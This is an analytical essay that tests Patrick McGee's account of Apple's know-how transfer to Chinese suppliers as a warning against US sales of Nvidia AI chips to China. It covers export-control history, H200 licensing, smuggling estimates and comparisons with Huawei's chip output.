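# Apple's transfer of manufacturing know-how to China as a warning about AI chip sales

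## The book, the chip sales and the argument that connects them

In *Apple in China*, published in May 2025, the journalist Patrick McGee argues that Apple trained and equipped its Chinese suppliers so thoroughly that it did more than any other company to build the country's advanced electronics industry. Since then, the US government has repeatedly changed its position on whether Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI processors, may sell its chips in China. Opponents of those sales point to Apple's history, or to the wider pattern of foreign companies building up Chinese competitors, and warn that the United States would again be strengthening a rival.

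Apple largely passed on know-how, the practical skill of making something, which is hard to write down and which people learn by working alongside others who have it. Nvidia would be selling a finished product. Whether the warning still applies despite this difference depends on what Apple's history proves, what a buyer gains from a chip, and whether the buyer then comes to depend on the seller.

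### McGee and his thesis

McGee wrote for the *Financial Times* from 2013 to 2025, reporting from Hong Kong, Germany and California. He was the paper's principal Apple reporter from 2019 to 2023, then took two years' leave to write the book, which draws on more than 200 interviews. He compares the scale of Apple's spending on Chinese production to that of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War, and calls it "an epic transfer of knowledge". By his account, that transfer gave a large push to Made in China 2025, the Chinese government's 2015 plan to lead in advanced manufacturing. He says it also left Apple so reliant on Chinese factories that the government could put pressure on the company, hence the book's subtitle, *The Capture of the World's Greatest Company*. Apple has called the book "full of inaccuracies".

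### AI chips, compute and export controls

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Training a model means passing huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers a little at a time. Most of that work is multiplying large grids of numbers. An AI chip does thousands of these multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor. The finished model needs the same kind of arithmetic every time somebody uses it.

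Compute is the amount of such calculation available to a developer. With more of it, a company can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers. *Ball game’s over* (2026), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, says Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones because US restrictions have left their developers short of compute. The commentary is generally critical of those restrictions, which makes its admission that they hold Chinese models back more credible.

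Nvidia designs its chips but does not make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures the H200, the model at the centre of the current dispute. Nvidia also supplies CUDA, a software platform that many AI developers use to write programs for its chips. To move a CUDA program to another company's processor, a developer has to adapt the code and test it again. When switching is so expensive that a customer stays with the same supplier, economists call it lock-in. Supporters of chip sales base much of their case on lock-in.

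Three kinds of Nvidia chip come up repeatedly in the policy debate. The H200 is part of Nvidia's Hopper generation. The H20 is a weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules on sales to China. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper.

Those rules are export controls, which forbid certain sales abroad or require the seller to get a licence. The US Commerce Department administers them. They apply to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan because the chips are designed and made with American technology.

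### US policy from 2022 to December 2026

In 2019 the first Trump administration cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer, from American technology, including semiconductors. The controls of October 2022, under President Joe Biden, applied to the whole country. According to Brookings, they denied Chinese companies the most powerful AI chips, the equipment to make such chips at home, and the components to build that equipment. A year later the administration extended the rules to close technical gaps and combat smuggling.

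Nvidia responded with the H20. The company sold hundreds of thousands of the chips to Chinese customers and earned between $12 billion and $15 billion from them in 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released AI models that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. DeepSeek had optimised the models for the H20, and the Chinese technology companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy the chip to run them in their own data centres.

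In April 2025 the second Trump administration stopped H20 sales, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the Commerce Department reversed itself and said it would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and Trump defended the arrangement by calling the chip "obsolete". By then Chinese authorities had begun to discourage purchases, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making the H20.

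Trump went further in December 2025 and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. Under a January 2026 rule, officials review each license application individually, subject to security conditions. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, the government collects its share as a 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. The Commerce Department approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

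Deliveries were slow to follow approval. According to Brookings, Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies by mid-May 2026 because the Chinese government would not let them buy the chips. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, as reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first known deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

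H200s have reached China, though how many is uncertain. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. People familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government was withholding approval for large-scale imports. At the commonly quoted price of roughly $30,000 per H200, $2.4 billion would pay for about 80,000 chips, which is in the range of the reported deliveries but far below the reported stockpile. The stockpile estimate may be wrong, but if it is right, Nvidia must have booked most of those chips in some other way.

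Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Chinese companies can also obtain compute by renting time on Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, without importing anything. Brookings cites reports that ByteDance and Alibaba have done this in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had announced that exporters would need a licence to supply American chips to companies based in China, even for sites in other countries. The commentary describes this as an attempt to close the gap.

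Congress may soon write stricter limits into law. A scandal over the personal conduct of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who resigned in November and returned within two weeks, revived several bills that had been waiting there. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) counted at least four, and quoted the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, on a growing consensus for limits. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support cleared the way for lawmakers to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, drawing partly on Bloomberg's reporting,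 sets out their contents:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and give Congress 30 days in which to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would oblige companies, under Commerce Department rules, to keep track of their advanced AI chips after export, either by locating the chips or by monitoring stocks of them.
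- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and would require US permission for the servicing of restricted machines in China.

The 18-month ban would not cover the H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell, but the 30-day window would let Congress stop an H200 sale that the administration had approved. Nvidia's lobbying helped to defeat a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, in 2025. The new measures may be harder to stop because they are tied to the defence bill. Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants the bill's military spending and would have to sign almost anything that came with it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures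 pass at up to 65%.

### The warning as three premises and a conclusion

Critics of chip sales tend to invoke Apple as an example and leave the steps of the argument unstated. What follows is a reconstruction, and neither McGee nor any single critic has put the case in exactly this form:

1. Apple's teaching built Chinese capability.
2. Selling AI chips to China would build Chinese capability too.
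3. The sales would not keep China dependent on American technology.

Therefore the United States should refuse the sales.

The third premise is meant to counter the main strategic argument for the sales. Brookings describes the H200 decision as an attempt to get Chinese companies "hooked" on Nvidia's second-best chips so that they wouldn't bother to develop good ones of their own. If that worked, the United States could sell China a good deal of compute and still benefit on balance, because it would hold back Chinese chipmakers and keep control of a supply it could later cut off. Showing only that the chips are useful to China does not answer this argument. McGee's history seems to, because in his account the American side became dependent.

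Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also depends on judging that the harm of a stronger China outweighs what the United States would gain from selling, including Nvidia's revenue and the government's 25% share. People who agree on all the facts about chips could still disagree about that judgement.

The premises also call for different kinds of evidence. The first, that Apple *built* the capability, depends on what would have happened without Apple, so it is not enough to show that Apple's engineers taught and that Chinese suppliers improved. McGee's many interviews with people who were in the factories are good evidence of what Apple taught, but much weaker evidence of what Chinese companies would have learned without Apple. It would help to compare Apple's suppliers with similar companies that never worked for Apple, and to know how much other foreign customers and the Chinese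 state contributed. It would also help to trace where the skills went afterwards, for instance whether suppliers used what they had learned from Apple in work for Chinese brands.

The analogy is most vulnerable where "capability" changes meaning between the first premise and the second. In Apple's case, it means the ability to manufacture. A Chinese company that buys an H200 gains the ability to train and run AI models, which is valuable, but it does not learn to make an H200. The evidence on the second premise is therefore mostly about how much compute the sales would add to what Chinese companies can already get from domestic chips, rented data centres and smuggling, and how much that would improve their models. The Apple comparison also depends on whether owning the chips helps Chinese engineers design or manufacture their own. A critic of the sales could argue for the second premise from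 compute alone, without the Apple comparison.

The third premise is a prediction about behaviour that can be partly tested against the record since 2022. If lock-in is strong, Chinese developers should stay with Nvidia and CUDA whenever they are allowed to, and Chinese chipmakers should lose customers and slow down when Nvidia's products are on sale. If it is weak, developers should move their software to domestic chips at a tolerable cost. But the Chinese government also influences what companies buy. It pursues self-reliance, a policy of replacing foreign technology with Chinese technology, and has held back H200 imports that its own companies wanted. Any test of lock-in therefore has to consider both what buyers would choose and what their government will let them buy, and for how long.

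## What Apple taught Chinese suppliers, and how much of China's rise it explains

The first premise of the warning is that Apple taught its Chinese suppliers how to manufacture. Most of this teaching took place on factory floors. According to *How Apple helped China become America's biggest tech rival* (McGee, 2025), Apple's chief executive Tim Cook told Chinese leaders in May 2016 that the company was transferring "tacit knowledge" to entire industries. Tacit knowledge is know-how, such as being able to tell from a tray of rejected parts which machine has drifted out of adjustment. A company can license a patent or email a drawing, but it has to send people to teach that kind of judgement.

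### How the transfer worked

In the late 1990s, a Western computer brand could leave nearly everything, including design, to a Taiwanese manufacturer, which sometimes offered a catalogue of models to choose from. Apple kept design for itself, and its designers came up with products that no factory knew how to make. McGee told the podcast ChinaTalk that Apple's own engineers said the first design for the translucent 1998 iMac was impossible to build even once in a laboratory. Apple therefore had to invent production methods along with its products. This work fell to manufacturing design engineers, most of them based in California, who flew to Asia to train, supervise and equip the suppliers. McGee says that by 2019, 50 Apple engineers a day were flying first class from San Francisco.

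If a factory lacked the right equipment, Apple bought it. In a single year, it bought more than 10,000 CNC machines to carve laptop cases out of solid aluminium. Manufacturers had mostly used these computer-controlled cutting tools for prototypes. Apple also contracted for the entire output of the Japanese maker Fanuc for years ahead, which shut out Apple's competitors.

Suppliers accepted lower profit margins in return for this help. Apple's chief negotiator, Tony Blevins, would put rival suppliers in adjacent hotel rooms and walk from one to the next, pushing the price down. Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembled most iPhones, had a net profit margin of 10.6% in 2000, its first year of major work for Apple. The margin was 4.6% in 2007 and 2.4% in 2011, according to *How the iPhone was Made in China* (2025), an extract from McGee's book in China Books Review. From 2007 to 2011, Foxconn's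 revenue doubled from $53 billion to $107 billion, but its profit barely changed.

Doug Guthrie, a China scholar whom Apple hired to explain its political troubles there, asked suppliers why they put up with such terms. They told him they couldn't leave because "we learn so much." McGee calls this bargain the Apple Squeeze. Foxconn's founder, Terry Gou, seems to have been the first to understand it. Tony Fadell, who ran Apple's iPod division, told McGee that he would return to a Foxconn plant and recognise nobody. Gou, he said, had moved the engineers Apple had trained to production lines for customers such as Dell and given Apple a new group to teach.

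### The glass on the first iPhone

The iPhone that Steve Jobs presented in January 2007 had a plastic screen. Two weeks later, after the keys in his pocket scratched his prototype, he told his engineers to make the screen glass. Apple had promised to release the phone in June, and an earlier glass version had failed every one-metre drop test.

Corning, an American glassmaker, supplied an unusually hard glass that it had developed in the 1960s and never managed to sell. The Chinese glass specialist Lens Technology cut, shaped and tempered it. TPK, a Taiwanese start-up with a factory in the mainland city of Xiamen, added the invisible circuitry that registers a finger, and Foxconn did the final assembly. McGee says in WBUR's *Did Apple empower China?* (2025), a radio interview, that Apple's engineers slept in Lens's Shenzhen factory for weeks while they worked out the method. Apple and its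 suppliers also developed a way to etch a touch sensor on both sides of a sheet of glass, when existing processes handled only one, and a way to bond the display, sensor and cover into a single piece.

Both suppliers were already good at closely related work before they worked with Apple. Zhou Qunfei had founded her glass company in 1993, and 11 years later it had 1,000 workers making small screens for Motorola. TPK's founder, Michael Chiang, had worked on touch panels since 1997 and had shown the technology to Nokia before Apple took an interest. One iPhone engineer told McGee that the first phones "100% would not have shipped" without TPK. Apple brought the suppliers a problem nobody had solved, a deadline and some of its best engineers.

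Outsiders long underrated what China gained from such work. Brookings' *China a Manufactured Chimera Part Two* cites a breakdown of the iPhone 3GS in which only $6.50, or 3.6% of the phone's value, came from China, and it lists the touchscreen among the imported parts. McGee replies that analysts who took the phone apart missed the machines and processes used to make it. He is right about learning, because the 3.6% measures how much of each phone's value was added in China, and suppliers can learn a great deal from work that earns them little.

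### From Apple's suppliers to Chinese phone brands

Apple did not want any supplier to depend on it for more than half of its revenue, because a design change could then suddenly bankrupt the supplier, as had already happened to several. iPhone sales rose from about 5 million in 2007 to more than 230 million in 2015, so a supplier growing with Apple had to find other customers almost as quickly. Many of those customers were Chinese phone makers, led by Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. Chinese brands' share of their home market rose from 10% in 2009 to 35% in 2011 and 74% in 2014, according to Counterpoint Research figures that McGee quotes. He concludes that Apple "gave birth to the Chinese smartphone industry".

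Skilled people moved too. McGee writes in the book that around 2012 an Apple executive and a Foxconn executive found Chinese companies recruiting outside a Foxconn factory. One of Foxconn's top engineers came over, shook hands and said he now worked for Huawei, which the Apple executive had never heard of.

The timing fits McGee's account, but the market shares do not show where the phone makers' skills came from. Google's open-source Android software, which spread in the same years, gave any manufacturer a capable operating system. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese industry who co-hosted the ChinaTalk interview, called the suppliers "a mixed bag." He said Apple developed some of them, while others were already serving Oppo and Vivo when they won their first Apple contract. Those suppliers had learned some of their skills from Chinese brands and brought them to Apple's supply chain.

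Liang-rong Chen's *Did Tim Cook Create China's Manufacturing Dominance?* draws on more than a decade of reporting in Taiwan and China. It argues that Apple invested most deeply in Taiwanese suppliers, and that many of China's strongest technology companies grew out of the huge phone-making industry around Shenzhen. McGee's own example partly supports this, since TPK and Foxconn are both Taiwanese. But their factories were on the mainland and full of mainland workers and engineers, some of whom left for Chinese companies, so Taiwanese ownership does not show that the know-how stayed with Taiwanese companies.

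### What the $275 billion counts

The book's best-known figure came from Apple's response to political pressure. In March 2013, within days of Xi Jinping becoming president, Chinese state media attacked Apple over its warranties. The company came to fear that Beijing would block its products or force it into joint ventures with Chinese partners. Its staff in China calculated that Apple was contributing $55 billion a year to the country by 2015. In 2016 Apple pledged $275 billion over five years, the same annual rate. The technology news site The Information revealed the deal in 2021.

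McGee writes that most of the $55 billion went to paying and training three million workers in the supply chain, and the rest went to equipment. Wages do not normally count as investment, but McGee told ChinaTalk that Chinese rules let a foreign carmaker count the cost of training workers for a new production line during its first 18 to 24 months. Apple redesigned its products so often that its lines were always new, so it claimed wages year after year. Much of the total was therefore ordinary pay for making goods that Apple sold.

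The $55 billion figure also seems high for three million workers. It comes to roughly $18,000 each, about twice the average Chinese manufacturing wage in 2015. Either equipment made up more of the total than McGee's description suggests, or Apple's staff counted generously.

McGee's comparison with the Marshall Plan holds up as arithmetic. The United States spent about $13.3 billion on the plan between 1948 and 1952. American consumer prices were about ten times as high in 2016 as in 1949, which makes the plan worth roughly $133 billion in 2016 dollars:

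$13.3 billion × 10 ≈ $133 billion

$275 billion ÷ $133 billion ≈ 2.1

Apple's pledge was thus about twice as large, though it covered five years and the Marshall Plan four. The comparison is weaker in economic terms, because Marshall aid was mostly grants, whereas Apple received phones and computers for its money. The $55 billion was also only about 0.5% of China's economy, which was worth about $11 trillion in 2015.

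Chen Jing, a Chinese commentator on manufacturing, called McGee's story "greatly exaggerated" in a May 2025 review for The China Academy. He argued that the $55 billion figure was overstated and questioned the Marshall Plan comparison. In his view, the book shows a Western habit of crediting American companies for China's rise and ignoring what the Chinese could do themselves. McGee has not answered him directly in any of these interviews, but he told ChinaTalk that anyone who doubts the $55 billion is arguing with Apple and with Beijing, which accepted the figure. Their agreement cannot replace an audit, because Apple wanted to look indispensable and Chinese officials had no reason to play down its contribution. Chen Jing is right to distrust the total, but his objection does much less to weaken the evidence about what engineers did in the plants, which does not depend on the total.

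### What the 28 million workers learned

McGee also writes that Apple has trained at least 28 million workers since 2008, "the vast bulk" of them in China. He compares this with the labour force of California. When he later appeared on WBUR, the host gave the figure as 28 million Chinese workers trained "in high tech and manufacturing".

Apple's *People and Environment in Our Supply Chain* (2024), however, describes the 28 million as supplier employees trained in their workplace rights. Suppliers give this training, generally when a new employee starts, and it covers labour law, health and safety, and the protections in Apple's code of conduct. The count is worldwide. In 2023 suppliers trained more than two million people in 12 countries and regions. McGee is probably right that most of the 28 million were in China, where Apple did about 90% of its production.

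Apple keeps a separate count of people who have taken technical, professional and other courses. Apple (2019) reported both totals, as did the 2024 report and Apple's *People and Environment in Our Supply Chain* (2026):

| Total since 2008, as of | Trained on workplace rights | Took skills and other courses |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 17.3 million | 3.6 million |
| 2023 | more than 28 million | more than 7 million |
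| 2025 | more than 33 million | more than 10 million |

Even the figures in the right-hand column cover more than training in manufacturing skills, because they include what Apple calls "enrichment". A narrower programme for technicians who look after automated equipment had reached a little over 25,000 people by 2023.

The 28 million figure therefore shouldn't be used to argue about how much know-how Apple passed on. Apple may still have taught its suppliers a lot, but nobody has published a count of the teaching that happened on the job. An engineer who spent three weeks learning to temper glass beside an Apple specialist may not appear in either column, because that teaching was part of the work.

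### How much of China's rise Apple explains

McGee's claims about Apple's role in China's rise vary in strength. In the Times article he writes that "China wouldn't be China today without Apple." On ChinaTalk he complained that people who see short clips of him think he is saying China would be nothing without Apple, when his point is that Apple could not manage without China. In the same interview he claimed more modestly that China was not building high-quality electronics in the early 2000s and that Apple was instrumental in changing this.

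Apple complained of inaccuracies in the book, as the Taipei Times (2025) also reported, but did not identify a particular error. The two figures that most need correcting both came from Apple, although it was McGee who presented the 28 million as evidence of industrial training.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet policy, reviewed McGee's book for the Internet Governance Project and largely accepts its history. He writes that China received "a huge transfer of knowledge and expertise" that eventually let its companies compete in world markets. But he thinks McGee distorts good research by treating China's development as a threat. Mueller credits the transfer to open competition, which in his view made American and Chinese companies richer and gave consumers better products. He also denies that Beijing has "captured" Apple. His review is useful for assessing the warning about chips because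 he accepts its first premise, that Apple transferred know-how to China, while opposing the politics that critics build on it.

Even if Apple taught Chinese suppliers a great deal, McGee's own reporting indicates that others contributed too. He says that nobody, including Cook, was the architect of the move to China. Apple arrived late, after suppliers to the big PC brands had started moving there for cheap and plentiful labour. Taiwanese entrepreneurs had been building factories on the mainland since the 1980s. Foxconn in particular knew how to bargain with local officials for land, labour and tax breaks, and McGee told Taiwan News that Apple could not have expanded so fast without such companies.

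The Chinese state also did a great deal. It held the currency down, which made exports cheap, and used tariffs to encourage companies to make components locally. Local officials, whose careers depended on growth, competed to attract factories. The government also helped move rural workers, part of a floating population of some 220 million migrants, to the plants. Household registration rules kept these migrants from using city schools and welfare, so many went from factory to factory as production rose and fell. Before a product launch, temporary staff could make up 50% or even 80% of an Apple supplier's workforce.

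Other foreign companies also taught Chinese suppliers and workers. Motorola was buying glass from Zhou years before the iPhone, and Volkswagen and General Motors trained workers for their own Chinese production lines. Chan sees Apple's history as part of a wider pattern in which China invited foreign manufacturers in so that its workers, engineers and managers could learn from them. The learners also deserve credit. Zhou began by polishing watch glass for about a dollar a day. She hated the job, but she was keen to learn, and her boss offered her the chance to study the science behind it.

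McGee sometimes forgets these other causes. In 2017 Cook said that a meeting of America's tooling engineers, who make the moulds and fixtures for mass production, might not fill a room, while China's would fill several football fields. McGee told WBUR that China has so many because a team sent by Cook "has trained all of them". That cannot be right, because his own book describes Foxconn winning Western customers around 2000 by making their moulds and tools without charging upfront, which required tooling engineers of its own.

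*Apple's Supply Chain*, by Vishnu Venugopalan, finds that Apple now buys many components in China, which it relied on mainly for final assembly a decade earlier. But Chinese-owned companies still generally supply the lower-value parts. Foreign companies, including Japanese ones, own many of the factories in China that make the more valuable components.

McGee's interviews give good evidence of what Apple taught, but they cannot show how quickly Chinese companies would have improved without it. An Apple engineer saw what a supplier learned from Apple, but would have seen much less of what it learned from Motorola, from Oppo or by trial and error. The Taipei Times columnist wanted to hear less from engineers at Apple's headquarters and more from Chinese workers, who might have described some of that other learning. McGee also obtained more than a thousand pages of internal Apple documents from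 a lawsuit. They show that executives privately believed Huawei's phones had become competitive, but not how Huawei had caught up.

China would very probably have built a large electronics industry without Apple, judging by a crude comparison with other industries. It became the world's largest producer of solar panels with no help from Apple, and by 2012 Huawei was already one of the two largest makers of telecoms network equipment. Without Apple, China's best factories would probably have taken longer to reach the standard needed to make a glass iPhone, though nobody can say how many years longer.

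The historian Chris Miller (2025), in *Apple's Supply Chain*, writes that Apple played "a major role in helping build China's capabilities", and the evidence supports this. McGee's stronger thesis, that Apple did more than any other company, is plausible, but nobody has made a comparable estimate for other candidates, such as Foxconn. Critics of chip sales need only Miller's claim, because Apple still strengthened a competitor even if it only made China's progress happen sooner. But the more of that progress China owed to its own policies and to what it learned from others, the less the United States could have prevented by holding back one company.

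## What China gains when it buys an AI chip

In January 2026 Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that selling H200 chips to China would be "exactly the same mistake yet again". He meant that American policymakers and companies had already given away their lead in important technologies and supply chains. Like other prominent opponents of the sales, he drew on the wider history of American business in China, and he did not name Apple.

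Matt Pottinger and Liza Tobin, who both worked for Trump in his first term, use telecoms as their example in The Free Press' *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI* (2025). Nortel and Lucent, once leading makers of network equipment, bet heavily on the Chinese market. Pottinger and Tobin say Huawei and other Chinese companies absorbed the two firms' expertise, displaced them in China and then ruined them abroad. Nortel's 2009 bankruptcy also had other causes, including an accounting scandal and the collapse of telecoms spending after 2000.

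Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, writes in The Wall Street Journal's *Giving China Chips Derails Trump Decoupling* (2025) that American companies accused Chinese ones of stealing their technology and then selling it abroad at below-market prices. His examples, from telecoms, self-driving cars, cranes and semiconductors, are alleged thefts, whereas Apple taught its suppliers on purpose.

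Some supporters of export controls doubt that the older industries are a good guide to chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a podcast interview from autumn 2025, the host Jordan Schneider argued that Chinese companies in those industries overtook Western rivals that were weak or not paying attention. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, has to catch Nvidia and TSMC while much of the world's capital is going into them, he said. His guest Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, agreed and added that Huawei's manufacturers cannot buy the machines that TSMC uses.

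McGee appears to have said little about Nvidia. In a December 2025 interview with the Hoover Institution, he called making Chinese companies depend on Nvidia's chips a "fine strategy", but criticised Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, for saying openly that this was his aim. He also said that Apple's mistake was to concentrate production in China and become vulnerable, not to trade with the country or open shops there. By that standard, Nvidia's chip sales are more like Apple's shops than its supply chain.

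The Economist compared Apple and Nvidia in *Move over, Tim Cook. Jensen Huang is America Inc's new China envoy* (2025). Both chief executives had lobbied Washington and Beijing to protect their Chinese business, but Nvidia did not rely on Chinese suppliers. None of its 20 largest suppliers was Chinese, while four of Apple's were, and Apple paid those four a total of $10 billion a quarter. Nvidia then earned about a sixth of its revenue in China, so Beijing could hurt its sales but had much less power over its production.

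### A finished chip and the skill of making one

To supply glass for the iPhone, Lens Technology had to learn to cut, shape and temper it to Apple's standard. A company that buys an H200 does not have to learn how to make the chip. TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan, in hundreds of steps, and knowledge of the machine settings and how to correct faults stays in its factories. The buyer's engineers install the chip in a server and write software for it.

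Buyers could also take the chip apart. With an electron microscope, a skilled team can photograph its layers and work out much of how its circuits fit together. This would help a rival designer, but it would not show a factory how to produce billions of tiny transistors with few enough defects to make the chip worth selling.

Huawei's history suggests that manufacturing chips is a harder problem for China than designing them. McGuire told ChinaTalk that in 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC manufactured it. After the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, he said, Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, and the one it made then was substantially worse. Huawei would therefore gain more from better manufacturing than from studying an H200.

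New sales would also add very little to what Chinese engineers can already study. Nvidia's H20s are already in China, and smugglers have brought in more advanced chips. A laboratory needs only a few samples to study a chip, so its engineers would learn almost nothing more from a shipment of 100,000.

Pottinger and Tobin fear a more direct transfer of technology. Chinese officials summoned Nvidia in 2025 to answer questions about the safety of the H20, and the two writers believe the aim was to make the company reveal its technology to Chinese chipmakers. They offer no evidence that Nvidia revealed anything. If Beijing required such disclosures as a condition of buying chips, the sales would be much more like Apple's transfer of manufacturing know-how.

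### More compute for Chinese AI companies

The most obvious gain is compute, which Chinese companies can use to train models or serve them to customers. Serving depends heavily on fast memory, because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly as it generates an answer. The H20 had fast memory but was slow at arithmetic, so it was better suited to serving than to training, while the H200 is good at both.

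DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy, according to the Rhodium Group, a research firm. DeepSeek's chief executive has called the bans on advanced chips the company's biggest challenge. Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official, cites similar public complaints from Alibaba and Tencent in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. Companies that want to buy chips have some reason to exaggerate the shortage, but complaining about it also means admitting a weakness to their customers and investors.

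Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A US rule that took effect on 19 November aims to restrict access to this kind of computing power.

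Moonshot's estimate is for the loss of all its overseas compute, so it does not show how much a particular shipment of H200s would help. But a company that expects its pace to halve without Nvidia's chips would presumably benefit from buying more of them.

Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date. One of the people who spoke to The Business Times blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The same person said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Chips are therefore only one of the things Chinese developers get from the United States, and the effect of losing them is hard to separate from the effect of losing the others.

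The same difficulty applies to Kimi K3, Moonshot's best-known model. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a banned Blackwell chip, and of using more GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also said that Moonshot had distilled a model made by the American company Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* that Huang disagreed. Even if Kratsios is right, nobody outside Moonshot can say how much the chips and the distillation each contributed to the model.

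China's military may also benefit. Pottinger and Tobin cite procurement records, reviewed by Business Insider, showing that it tried to obtain Nvidia chips for weapons systems, including robotic dogs. The records do not show that the military lacked an adequate substitute.

How much a sale adds depends on how much compute China already has. Feith cites an independent estimate that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. The middle estimate was 660,000, or about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of roughly two million H100s. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, with more and faster memory, so 100,000 H200s would have added about 5% to the total. The 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would have added about 30%.

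The smuggling estimate is uncertain, but a newer figure also points to a large number of chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). If each chip uses between 1.4 and 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is between 750,000 and 1.1 million chips. Legal sales would add to this substantial stock, but China's developers still complain of shortages, so they would probably use the extra chips.

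Opponents of the sales also say that selling chips to China would leave fewer for American customers. Cass told Congress that Nvidia could not meet demand, and that fast memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processor, were in short supply. *Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that H200 exports do not meaningfully compete with the newer chips that Nvidia makes for the American market. If CSIS is right, China would still gain compute, but not at the expense of American buyers.

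### How many Huawei chips would replace 100,000 H200s

The value of 100,000 H200s also depends on how easily China could replace them with its own chips. Huawei's 910C is the natural comparison. On paper, McGuire says, it performs slightly worse than an H100, but he thinks its performance in practice is quite a bit worse. Suppose that it does between a third and a half of an H200's work. This ratio is an assumption, and it would vary with the task. The number of 910Cs needed is then:

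100,000 ÷ 1/2 = 200,000

100,000 ÷ 1/3 = 300,000

If the 910C lived up to its specifications, the answer would be closer to 100,000.

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. The US Commerce Department said in 2025 that the company could make only 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported that autumn that Huawei would make 600,000 in 2026, double its current production, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. McGuire noted that others put the 2025 figure in the millions, but he found the Commerce Department's number more credible.

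The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates that Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to between 62,000 and 160,000 B300s, which are Blackwell chips. Feith, who gave this estimate to the Senate committee in June 2026, also says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. At five to one, the estimate corresponds to 310,000 to 800,000 Huawei chips.

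| Source of estimate | Year of production | Huawei AI chips | Share needed to replace 100,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 2025 | 200,000 | 100–150% |
| Implied by Bloomberg | 2025 | 300,000 | 67–100% |
| Bloomberg | 2026 | 600,000 | 33–50% |
| Institute for Progress, converted at five to one | 2026 | 310,000–800,000 | 25–97% |

Based on Bloomberg's figure for 2026, 100,000 H200s would provide as much computing power as a third to a half of Huawei's annual output. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would match two to three years of that output. These figures would be much smaller if Huawei were making millions of chips, but the estimates above give little support for that.

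The same 100,000 chips are a small quantity for the United States. The Institute for Progress puts American production in 2026 at 6.89 million B300-equivalents. At the ratios used here, 100,000 H200s equal 40,000 to 60,000 B300s, less than 1% of that total. Such a shipment could therefore matter a great deal to China without bringing it close to American levels of compute.

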